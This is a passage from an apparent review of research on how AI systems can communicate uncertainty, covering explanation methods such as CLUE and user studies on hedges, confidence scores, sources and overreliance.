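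People may forget a general limitation by the time it affects them, so the system should repeat it when it applies to a particular answer. In another of Google PAIR's examples, a running app suggests a route after 6 p.m. and warns that its recommendations don't account for street lighting. The guide recommends this over telling the runner to be careful, because the runner learns what to check. It also recommends explaining more when more is at stake. A navigation app might not need to explain the arrival time for a daily commute, but it should tell someone driving to the airport that its traffic data refresh only once an hour.

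The rest can wait until someone asks for it. Ruth could tap a message to see the ten answers or the passage from the leaflet. Schmude and colleagues tested explanations on request by letting people question a researcher about the two systems. Participants became more confident in their decisions but had trouble finding information and judging how well they understood it. People can't ask about a problem they don't know exists, so a warning that a key claim has no source should appear without a tap.

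A reasonable rule is to show, along with the answer, only what could change the user's next step. For Ruth, this might be a single message: "Ask a pharmacist before taking ibuprofen. We found no source saying it is safe at your age, and the chatbot gave conflicting answers." Google PAIR similarly advises designers to consider leaving out confidence scores that don't affect decisions. Some products, such as a phone camera that adjusts to the light, need no explanation.

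### Explaining conflicts in the evidence

Writing such messages by hand works for a few predictable problems, but a system that answers millions of questions has to generate them. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) presents CLUE, a method that generates them when the evidence conflicts.

Suppose the claim is "Ibuprofen is safe for people who take lisinopril." One passage reports that short-term use had little effect on blood pressure, and another reports kidney damage in older people who took both drugs. CLUE works in four steps:

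1. A language model gives a probability to each of three verdicts, which are that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does neither. CLUE computes the entropy of these probabilities. For 50%, 40% and 10%, the entropy is 0.94, close to the maximum of 1.10. For 90%, 5% and 5%, it is only 0.39.
2. CLUE examines the model's attention, the internal weights that control how much the model draws on one word when processing another. It uses them to find pairs of phrases from different texts that the model links strongly, such as "safe" in the claim and "kidney damage" in the second passage.
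3. Another language model labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
4. The first model receives the three most important pairs. It then writes its verdict and explains how the agreements and conflicts affect its certainty. In one version, CLUE also shifts the model's attention toward those phrases as it writes.

The result might be "I am unsure because the first passage suggests that short-term use is fine, but the second reports kidney damage in older people." This is more useful to Ruth than "50% confident," because she can see that the second passage is about people her age.

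An explanation is helpful only if it reflects what made the model uncertain. To test this, the researchers inserted random adjectives and adverbs into the text and measured how much each one changed the model's uncertainty, measured as entropy. A faithful explanation should be more likely to mention the words that changed it most. When the researchers asked three models to explain their uncertainty without CLUE, the correlation between a word's effect and whether the explanation mentioned it was slightly negative, between −0.03 and −0.13. CLUE raised the correlation to between 0.005 and 0.10, but a perfect score would be 1, so the explanations still tracked the model's uncertainty only weakly. On average, they also mentioned at most 44% of the phrase pairs that CLUE supplied.

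Sun and colleagues acknowledge that CLUE covers only uncertainty from conflicting evidence, not from missing evidence or gaps in the model's knowledge. If both passages contained the same mistake, CLUE would report that they agreed. It also needs data on a model's internal activity, which companies that sell access to their models don't usually provide.

### Choosing the explanation by type of uncertainty

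Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, propose a method for classifiers that covers more than one cause. It measures both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty and uses them to choose what to tell the user:

- If epistemic uncertainty is high, the program withholds the usual explanation and says that the model lacks training on such cases.
- If epistemic uncertainty is low but aleatoric uncertainty is high, it gives a counterfactual explanation, which shows what would have to be different for the output to change. Here, this is the most similar training example with a different label.
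- If both are low, it lists the features that mattered most, using SHAP.

The first rule prevents a misleading kind of explanation. In a dataset on types of glass, the researchers looked at the sample with the highest epistemic uncertainty. SHAP attributed the prediction mainly to the sample's barium content and refractive index, but the sample was far from the training examples on both measures, so the model had little basis for using them. The rule seems too limited, though, because it withholds only the explanation. If the model has too little data for a meaningful explanation, users should probably be wary of the prediction too, and in a medical case the system might do better to abstain.

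The second rule suits borderline cases. A patient whose scan gives an uncertain result might learn more from hearing that a very similar scan had a different diagnosis than from a long list of features. The researchers found across ten datasets that the closest example with a different label tended to be more similar to the case when aleatoric uncertainty was higher. With one uncertainty measure, the correlations between uncertainty and distance to that example ranged from −0.45 to −0.89. But that measure is high when a case's neighbors have conflicting labels, which almost guarantees that an example with a different label is nearby. With a measure that doesn't use neighbors, the correlations were much weaker and were positive for two of the datasets.

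SHAP explanations also tended to be more stable when aleatoric uncertainty was low, which supports the third rule. The experiments show that some explanations are more stable or closer to the case, but they included no users, so they don't show that people understand those explanations better or make better decisions. The method also depends on separating the two kinds of uncertainty, which existing estimates often fail to do. It has no rule for unclear questions such as Ruth's.

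### When the uncertainty lies in interpretation

The table assumes that an answer is right or wrong and that the user wants to know which. *Beyond Quantification* (Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) argues that some of the most important uncertainty in professional work doesn't fit this assumption. It distinguishes epistemic uncertainty from "hermeneutic" uncertainty, which exists when people can legitimately interpret the same situation in different ways. A 70% chance that an infection is bacterial is a meaningful estimate, but the paper argues that a 70% chance that a student's reading of a novel shows cultural bias is not, because informed teachers could disagree about what counts as bias.

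Delacroix and colleagues' main example is a patient who visits her doctor often with vague, changing complaints that might indicate domestic abuse. An AI system could estimate the probability of each medical condition that fits her symptoms, but the doctor would still have to decide how to interpret symptoms that trauma may have affected, what to write in the record, and whether to ask about abuse when asking might put her at risk. They suggest replacing the score with a message saying that the pattern of visits calls for attention to family dynamics as well as symptoms, and that giving the patient more time to talk might reveal something relevant.

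They propose that groups of physicians, ethicists and patient advocates, rather than developers alone, decide when such a message should appear and how to word it, and revise both with experience. For teachers, they suggest marking which comments on an essay concern technical errors and which involve a disputed interpretation. They also warn that relying only on numbers could weaken professionals' ability to notice what the numbers leave out, although they present no experiment that tests this.

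The objection is right about what the doctor should do, but probabilities can still be useful in such cases. Whether someone is abusing the patient is a question of fact, even if nobody can answer it with certainty. If a study had found abuse in a third of patients with similar patterns of visits, the doctor would want to know, though the decision whether to ask would also depend on the patient's safety and wishes.

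The suggested message could itself put the patient in danger if it appeared in a record that her partner could read. This is a good reason to involve people who work with abuse victims in deciding what the message says and where it appears.

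## Do confidence scores and hedges help users decide when to rely on AI?

The messages written for Ruth would help only if they led her to a better decision about the chatbot's answer. Experiments usually test simpler uncertainty cues, such as a confidence percentage, a phrase like "I'm not sure," or a highlight over doubtful words. These cues often change what people do, but they don't always improve people's decisions.

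### How researchers measure reliance

In a typical experiment, people answer questions with advice from an AI system, some of which the researchers know is wrong. Different groups see the same advice with different cues, or with none. The researchers compare how often people agree with the AI, how often their final answers are right, whether they check other sources, and how much they say they trust the system.

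How often users agree with an AI system is easy to measure but hard to interpret. Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, and users who reject an answer give the opposite one. One user accepts every answer. A second, who has read an alarming article about AI, rejects 30 at random. A third sees a useful cue and also rejects 30, most of which are wrong.

| User | Answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Final answers that are right |
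|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Rejects 30 at random | 70 | 24 | 14 | 62 |
| Rejects 30 using a good cue | 70 | 12 | 2 | 86 |

Appropriate reliance means accepting AI outputs when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. Accepting wrong outputs is overreliance, and rejecting right ones is underreliance. Two cautious users can both agree with the AI 70% of the time, even though one of them rejects answers at random and would have done better by accepting everything. Researchers therefore have to look at right and wrong advice separately to tell whether a confidence score or hedge helps.

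Even then, a person who agrees with the AI might have reached the same answer alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. To address this problem, 20 of them had people answer first, then see the advice and decide whether to change their answer. Researchers can then count how often people who started out wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who started out right resist wrong advice. Of the 22 experiments, 20 used novices and about seven used a simulated AI system, so the results may not apply to experts using real systems.

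### Confidence that readers can't see

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people can judge an ordinary answer that has no cue about the model's confidence. They computed each model's confidence from its internal probabilities but didn't show it to the 122 participants, who saw each question with the model's answer and explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. The researchers included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

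The hidden confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The readers' estimates did only slightly better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.6. Readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

In a second experiment, 179 people saw explanations that researchers had instructed the models to write with low, medium or high confidence, using openings such as "I am not sure," "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure." Readers' estimates rose with the confidence of the wording, but also with the length of the explanation. People found long explanations more convincing than short ones, and short ones more convincing than an answer with no explanation. The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with none.

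Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording always matched the model's hidden confidence. The table shows the results. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between confidence and accuracy.

| Measure | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model's hidden confidence | 10.4 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
| Calibration error, readers of ordinary explanations | 26.4 | 29.1 | 16.5 |
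| Calibration error, readers of matched wording | 15.0 | 22.5 | 11.1 |
| AUROC, model's hidden confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUROC, readers of ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| AUROC, readers of matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The improvement is substantial, but no group of readers saw only matched wording. The researchers kept the ratings from the second experiment where the wording happened to fit the model's confidence and dropped the rest. They also chose the boundaries between low, medium and high confidence that gave the best results. Other boundaries also produced an improvement on average, but a smaller one.

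In the multiple-choice experiments, people also answered each question themselves. Matched wording improved their judgments about the AI but did not make their own answers more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. People could tell that an answer was doubtful, but most didn't know enough to find a better one.

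Instructing a model to sound unsure can also produce bad reasoning. When asked about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. When instructed to sound unsure, it suggested that the carts might be moving in different directions.

### "I'm not sure, but"

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight hard yes-or-no questions about medicine and let them look things up, as people usually can outside a laboratory. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from a fictional search engine. The researchers had adapted these from answers Microsoft's Copilot gave in July 2023, and four of the eight were right.

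For two of the groups, the researchers added a hedge to half of the answers. One group saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me." The other saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like."

| Group | Same answer as the AI | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
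| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |

First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" raised accuracy by about nine percentage points. Impersonal hedges such as "it's not clear" produced a smaller gain that could be due to chance. When the researchers compared the two groups directly, they found no statistically significant difference in agreement or accuracy, so the results don't show that first-person hedges work better. People who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system in future. They were also more likely to attribute the uncertainty to the system's own limitations, while the other group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question.

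Hedges reduced overreliance but didn't eliminate it. When the AI was wrong, people who saw no hedges got 33.0% of the questions right, compared with 64.7% for people without AI. In the group shown first-person hedges, people were right 52.0% of the time when a wrong answer had a hedge and 43.6% when it didn't. When the AI was right, a first-person hedge lowered people's accuracy slightly, from 92.2% to 89.2%, and an impersonal hedge lowered it more, from 94.8% to 83.1%.

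The gain is surprising because Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random. A hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other, so choosing the opposite answer wouldn't have helped. The hedges probably worked by prompting people to check other sources. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet themselves for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. The group without AI was highly accurate, which shows that searching was a good strategy for these questions.

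### Marking words, steps or whole answers

A chatbot's answer can contain several claims, so a more detailed cue might tell people where to look for mistakes. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 people and eight medical questions from the same collection that Kim and colleagues had used. GPT-4o mini wrote the answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no cue. The others saw one of three displays:

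- a bar showing one uncertainty score for the whole answer
- a diagram of the reasoning, with a score for each step
- red highlighting on individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability

Highlighting words made people agree with the AI more often, 73.0% of the time compared with 67.4% without a cue. Agreement rose by about the same amount whether the AI was right (from 82.7% to 88.6%) or wrong (from 51.7% to 57.3%), so the highlighting didn't help people spot errors.

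The experiment doesn't show why. One possible reason is that a word can have a low probability just because a synonym would have fit equally well. Readers who see red on harmless words may learn to ignore it or assume words without red are reliable. Some participants said the highlighting guided their attention, while others called it "visual noise."

Scores on reasoning steps didn't significantly change agreement, but people who saw them searched the web for only 24.7% of the questions, compared with 34.2% without a cue. They also clicked fewer of the links in the answers, but the paper's figures for link clicks are inconsistent, so the size of that drop is unclear. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram instead of checking outside sources. This is risky because the model that wrote the answer also produced the scores.

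None of the displays reliably changed accuracy, which was 65.7% without a cue and between 61.7% and 64.8% with one. Level of detail may not be the only reason for the differences between displays, because the word scores came from the model's probabilities and the other scores from its own statements about its confidence. The researchers argue that these methods reflect how developers produce such scores in practice.

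### Hedges in the right and wrong places

Kim and colleagues used random hedges, so their results can't show how much a well-placed hedge would help. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) measured this using recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece, and an AI model picks one of 24 similar pieces and places it. The person can't see the board and must rely on the model's message alone.

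The researchers showed these exchanges to 210 people and asked whether they would accept each move or do something else, such as undo it or ask the AI to explain. The AI had picked the right piece only about 36% of the time. The table leaves out one group, which could see the board.

| What people saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
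| The message and a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| The same, with hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| The same, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |

When people saw only the original message, they couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. Hedges on wrong moves helped a great deal, even though only about half of those moves had one. However, the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to put the hedges, which a real system couldn't do.

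The last row is more realistic. The researchers asked the model how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge whenever the model spread its probabilities widely enough over the pieces. Of these hedges, 69% were on wrong moves, but hedges placed at random would have been almost as accurate, because about 64% of all the moves were wrong. The hedges also made people doubt right moves. When a right move had a hedge, people accepted it 49% of the time, compared with 87% for the same moves without one.

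The problem persists in newer models. Poelitz and colleagues found that the same kind of signal predicted mistakes by GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 with an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.66. The human part of the study is limited because people were judging recordings and their choices had no effect on the game.

### Percentages, frequencies and track records

A confidence score can change people's beliefs about a model without changing whether they rely on it. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) found that a model's confidence significantly affected how accurate people thought it was. But the model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed generally had more influence on whether they followed its predictions.

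In the supplement to their paper, Rechkemmer and Yin report that confidence accounted for about 11% of the variation in people's beliefs about accuracy but only 0.3% of the variation in how often they agreed with the model, which could be due to chance. Stated accuracy had a statistically significant effect on agreement, but it accounted for only 0.7% of the variation. An earlier paper, *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), likewise found in a set of experiments that both stated and observed accuracy affected people's trust.

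Users need feedback on a system's answers to observe how accurate it is. A doctor may eventually learn whether a diagnosis was right, but someone who asks a chatbot about medieval trade routes may never find out. That person has to depend more on what the system shows them, such as a confidence score or a hedge.

The format of a number also matters. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), Cao, Liu and Huang had novices screen for skin cancer with an AI assistant, and 25% of the cases were cancer. They found that frequencies helped people adjust their reliance, which is why Ruth's message used counts instead of percentages. According to *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, how well people made decisions with the AI also depended on their age and familiarity with statistics.

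The nurse scheduling study shows how easily people misread a display of uncertainty. Sixteen hospital staff used a prototype that forecast how many nurses a ward would need and how many would be absent. Each forecast appeared as a line with a shaded band around it, which was wider when the forecast was less certain. The staff were very good at finding the days when the schedule needed a change. But they averaged only 0.38 out of 1 at finding the days with the most certain forecasts and 0.31 at finding those with the least certain, even though they could press a button to see an explanation of the bands.

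The bands also reduced the staff's average confidence in their decisions from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale. Lower confidence is reasonable when a forecast is uncertain, but many of the staff had misunderstood which forecasts were uncertain. The study was small. Because the researchers drew the bands by hand, it tested how well people read the display, not whether real uncertainty estimates would help them.

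### Notices that AI can make mistakes

Many chatbots display a permanent notice that AI can make mistakes. Because the same notice appears with every answer, it can't help anyone tell a right answer from a wrong one. It could still be useful if it led people to check more. If it only made them more suspicious, they would reject more answers without getting any better at spotting the wrong ones.

There is little direct evidence about the effects of these notices. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Metzger and colleagues, which found that disclaimers about a language model's limitations could reduce excessive trust. But lower trust doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions.

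People may also already know the information in a notice. Many participants in Villavicencio and colleagues' study checked answers even when they saw no cue, and some explained that chatbots had given them wrong information before. Warnings can also look like legal protection. One person in Kim and colleagues' study thought the system hedged "to absolve it of responsibility," and a notice that never changes is probably even easier to dismiss for that reason.

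### Why the results conflict

These studies disagree partly because their cues differed in quality. In the puzzle study, hedges greatly improved people's judgments when they marked real errors, but hedges with the same wording did not when they were based on the model's weak signal. The models in Steyvers and colleagues' study had a much better signal, and readers benefited from wording that matched it. Villavicencio and colleagues didn't calibrate their scores, and they suggest that overconfident scores may be one reason accuracy didn't improve.

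A good signal isn't enough if people can't act on it. Poelitz and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which confidence scores made people more willing to accept high-confidence recommendations but didn't improve their decisions, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. The people in Steyvers and colleagues' study had a similar problem, but Kim and colleagues' participants could search the web, which probably explains why even random hedges helped them.

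Villavicencio and colleagues' participants could also search the web, but even without a cue they were more careful than Kim and colleagues' participants. They reported using their own searches for about half of the questions, compared with 19% in Kim and colleagues' study. They also accepted 52% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 67%, so there was less overreliance for a cue to reduce. The difference may be because the later study put a search panel next to each question and recruited people with degrees. Public awareness of AI errors may also have grown between the two studies.

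The AI systems in these experiments (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and the 2023 version of Copilot) were also much weaker than current ones, and the researchers deliberately used hard questions or included many wrong answers. When a system is right half the time, as in both medical studies, a user who reverses some of its answers at random loses no accuracy on average. But if a system is right 95% of the time, a user who reverses 30% of its answers at random will be right only 68% of the time. Vague hedges could therefore do more harm with a better system than these experiments suggest.

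A cue that picks out likely errors could also be more useful when the system is more accurate, because few people will check every answer when 19 out of 20 are right. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong. It hedges 100 answers, including 40 of the wrong ones. Most of the hedged answers would be right, so some users might complain that the chatbot was too cautious. But a user who checked only those 100 answers could find 80% of the errors with a tenth of the work of checking them all.

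## Do reasons, evidence and alternative answers help more than a score?

A confidence score can help users decide which answers to check, but it doesn't help them do the checking. Someone who sees a 60% confidence score on a chatbot's answer about a medieval trade route still has to find out where the route went. Reasons, evidence and alternative answers give users something to examine. In experiments, evidence has helped a little, while reasons have often made people more willing to accept an answer whether or not it was right.

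### Why explanations can increase overreliance

Most explanations support the answer they come with. When that answer is wrong, the user reads reasons to believe it and may never see the evidence against it.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations help a person and an AI system do better together than either would alone. Earlier studies had found that explanations improved decisions only when the AI was more accurate than both the person and the two working together. Anything that makes people agree with such an AI more often will raise their accuracy, even if they learn nothing from it. Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. People did better with its help, but explanations didn't add to the improvement. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not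 it was right. Poelitz and colleagues summarize similar research in which explanations didn't improve performance beyond what people achieved with confidence scores alone.

Chatbot explanations have a similar effect. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers. Each question came with a response from a fictional language model that was wrong half the time. Some responses contained only an answer, while others added a paragraph of explanation, links to three sources, or both.

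| What people saw | Accuracy when Theta was right | Accuracy when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

The figures in the last column are low partly because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot test had got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones.

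Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong, so they did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta gave a wrong answer without sources, people wanted to ask one 65.3% of the time without an explanation, but only 27.6% of the time with one.

Whether an answer comes with an explanation may affect people's trust more than what the explanation says. Kim and colleagues cite research in which flawed and even meaningless explanations increased trust. They also watched 16 people use ChatGPT and found that many took its explanations as more or less faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. The experiments with planted hints showed that such explanations can leave out what actually changed an answer.

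### Sources that few people open

Sources were the only addition in the table that improved accuracy both when Theta was right and when it was wrong. Whether adding an explanation to the sources helps depends on how reliable the system is. Theta was right half the time, and people were right in 52.6% of cases with sources alone and 51.5% with sources and an explanation. If Theta had been right 95% of the time and people had reacted in the same way, the figures would have been 71.3% and 77.1%. The combination gives higher accuracy once the system is right more than about 57% of the time, so it would probably give better results on average with a current chatbot, although people would accept more of the remaining errors than with sources alone. People might react differently to a system they had found to be reliable.

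Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked on a link to a source. Overall, people clicked in only about a quarter of the cases where there was a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got the right answer more often than those who didn't (37.0% compared with 24.2%), but they were still wrong in most cases. Some of the difference may exist because careful people click more.

The links in this experiment led to real pages that were mostly accurate and relevant. Kim and colleagues warn that bad sources could make a wrong answer look better supported.

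### Evidence in the same window

People read much more of the evidence when they don't have to leave the page. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people judged an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, they saw the verdict, a certainty percentage and two documents they could open in the same window. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

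One group also saw an uncertainty explanation, which gave reasons for the percentage. The researchers generated these explanations with CLUE, the method that looks for agreements and conflicts in the evidence. A second group saw an explanation of the verdict, and a third saw only the verdict and percentage. In the third row of the table, which follows from the first two, a right decision means using a correct verdict or doing more research on an incorrect one.

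| Measure | Uncertainty explanation | Verdict explanation | Percentage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts used | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Incorrect verdicts used | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Right decisions | 69.6% | 68.3% | 68.7% |
| Decisions that people based partly on the evidence | 64.8% | 71.0% | 67.8% |
| Decisions that people based partly on the explanation | 59.5% | 61.4% | 34.4% |
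| People who opened every document | 55% | 57% | 83% |

The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used the verdicts. The group given uncertainty explanations used the fewest incorrect verdicts but also the fewest correct ones, and both differences could be due to chance.

People in every group named the evidence more often than anything else as a basis for their decisions. In the group that saw uncertainty explanations, however, the evidence's lead over the explanations was too small to be reliable. Overall, 64% of people opened both documents for every claim. In an early version of the task, people focused so much on the documents that they ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added a five-minute limit.

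Every group had the evidence, so the experiment doesn't show how much it improved decisions. People used only 36% of the incorrect verdicts, while Kim and colleagues' participants agreed with at least 68% of Theta's wrong answers. But the option of doing more research made it easier to reject a verdict, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Evidence can also mislead. Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources, and some people treated documents as more credible just because they contained statistics.

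The test also gave uncertainty explanations little chance to help, because the researchers selected claims so that high-certainty verdicts were wrong as often as low-certainty ones. People would have done better to ignore the certainty percentage, but they used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and only 46.5% of the others.

Some of the explanations were poor as well. One participant called some of the uncertainty explanations "very contradictory and confused." One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The system judged this false with 31% certainty. Its uncertainty explanation counted a sentence denying that a professor had said this as evidence against the claim, and a phrase from the same sentence as evidence for it. According to the verdict explanation, which was much clearer, the original quotation was about badly placed windmills, and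 a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy within three years.

### Answers that contradict themselves

An explanation can also expose an error by accident. In Kim and colleagues' study, one of Theta's answers wrongly put more than two thirds of South America's population in Brazil. Its explanation gave the two populations as about 430 million and 213 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained such contradictions. People agreed with those answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

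In a later experiment, reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) deliberately created contradictions and found a larger effect. They also tested whether a short lesson about AI makes people more careful. They recruited 604 people in August 2025. Three groups each watched a video of under five minutes that presented language models as either machines, tools or companions, and a fourth group watched no video. Everyone then answered eight questions with Theta's help.

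People agreed with 85.2% of the consistent responses and 62.3% of the contradictory ones. The videos made no significant difference to overall agreement, which was between 74% and 77% in every group. But people who watched the "machines" video, which explained how language models generate text, agreed with only 57.1% of the contradictory responses.

The extra caution didn't necessarily lead to better answers, because half of the contradictory responses were right. One correctly said that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then added that diving in the area was completely banned. Contradictions may be a better warning sign in ordinary use. In the earlier study, none of the 12 explanations for right answers contained a contradiction. However, Kim and colleagues had prompted ChatGPT to defend the wrong answers, which may have produced more contradictions than usual.

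### Ten answers instead of one

A chatbot could also answer the same question several times, so that users can see whether the answers agree. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed each of 19 people, nearly all graduate students, three versions of GPT-4's output for a single question: one answer, ten answers, and ten answers with similar passages highlighted in color. Participants then rated their workload, their trust in the model and how human it seemed. The researchers found no significant overall differences, but with so few people they could easily have missed a real one. They also measured opinions of the model rather than the quality of people's decisions.

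The interviews suggest that seeing several answers could both help and mislead people. In one puzzle, Keira and Clarissa have brothers, Olive has a sister, Keira is the oldest in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs. Who has an elder brother? The answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten responses in the paper's example began by naming Keira. One person who saw conflicting responses concluded that the model "has no idea what it's talking about." That was a sensible reaction, but anyone who took the most common answer would have been wrong.

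Agreement between answers could be even more misleading. One person said that if the main answer were always the same, "I wouldn't even check Google." That would be a mistake whenever the model makes the same error every time. Disagreement didn't always lower trust. One participant thought that differing answers about the inventor of the light bulb showed how much the model knew, and another found varied answers more human.

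### Showing where the doubt lies

Explanations of uncertainty can also show which part of a case makes a system uncertain, which a score alone can't do. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that wrongly predicted lung cancer in a 71-year-old man. The paper's method traced much of the model's uncertainty to the entry "Smoker: yes." An oncologist who saw this said that the entry wasn't enough and that doctors needed to know how much the man smoked.

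Wang and colleagues then tested the method with five medical experts and nine images of blood cells. The experts first saw the model's prediction and an uncertainty score. Six of the nine predictions were wrong, and the experts agreed with these wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. They then saw which parts of the image had made the model uncertain, and said whether this had changed their confidence in the prediction.

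Experts' confidence tended to rise when the prediction was right, and to fall when the prediction was wrong and the uncertainty score was high. When the prediction was wrong but the score was low, the results were mixed. In four of these responses, experts became more confident in a wrong prediction because the explanation matched their own doubts about the image. An explanation of uncertainty can therefore also increase overreliance if it makes the system seem to share the expert's judgment.

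The study is a reason to run a larger experiment, but it isn't good evidence that the explanations improve diagnosis. Only five experts took part, and they agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Even if those responses had been independent, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 58%. They weren't independent, because each expert gave six of them, and one expert who accepted every wrong prediction would account for half of the 12. The experts also didn't make a new decision after seeing the explanation, and the paper describes no comparison group that looked at the image again without the explanation.

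*U-Lens* presents a system that marks and ranks doubtful passages in long chatbot answers. The system explains why each passage might be wrong and suggests what to do next, such as searching the web or asking the model to clarify. Eighteen people used it to check an answer before passing it to an imaginary teammate. They did the same task with a simpler display that labeled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. They could make only five checks each time.

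People finished in 22.3 minutes on average with the full system, compared with 28.8 with the simpler display. They wasted an average of 0.13 of their five checks on passages that contained no error, compared with 1.75 with the simpler display, so the full system clearly helped them choose what to check. They also judged more of the checked passages correctly (72.5%, compared with 62.5%), but this difference could be due to chance, so the system may not have made them better at deciding whether a passage was true.

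We can't tell from the experiment how much the reasons helped, because people got them together with the ranking, the more precise marking and the suggestions. The ranking might account for most of the time saved, since 16 of the 18 people said they used the system's cues to decide where to look first. But 17 said the explanations helped them see what was at issue in a passage. One drawback was that some people paid less attention to unmarked text. One participant said of a sentence with no mark, "there is no way I would verify that sentence."

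### Has naming the cause been shown to help?

None of these experiments shows that people make better decisions when they know why a system is uncertain. Warren and colleagues came closest to testing this, but the only reason for uncertainty they covered was conflicting evidence, and they found no significant benefit. The other studies tested different kinds of information, combined several features or measured confidence instead of decisions.

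Some evidence suggests that professionals want to know why an AI is uncertain. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians about a hypothetical AI that prescribes medicines and refers uncertain cases to a clinician. When the AI was uncertain because several treatments were reasonable, the clinicians preferred a summary of the options. When it had seen too few similar cases, they preferred no recommendation.

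However, people's preferences are a weak guide to which explanations help them. Warren and colleagues' participants rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than the percentage alone, but they did not make better decisions with them. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) treats an explanation's faithfulness to the model, clarity and usefulness as qualities that researchers need to evaluate separately.

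A direct test would use answers whose cause of uncertainty the researchers already know. They could include ambiguous questions, questions about events after the model's training cut-off, and questions about things that vary, such as delivery times. Every participant would see the same answers with the same calibrated confidence scores. The researchers would then assign people at random to one of four groups:

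- The first group sees only the score.
- The second also sees the true cause, such as "The chatbot doesn't know which medicine you take."
- The third sees a cause of similar length that the researchers picked at random from the wrong ones.
- The fourth sees a suggested next step without a cause, such as "Tell the chatbot which medicine you take."

The third group matters most because any extra sentence might improve accuracy, as even randomly placed hedges did in the earlier medical experiment. If true and false causes helped equally, the improvement would not come from their content. The fourth group would show whether users need to know the cause or only what to do about it.

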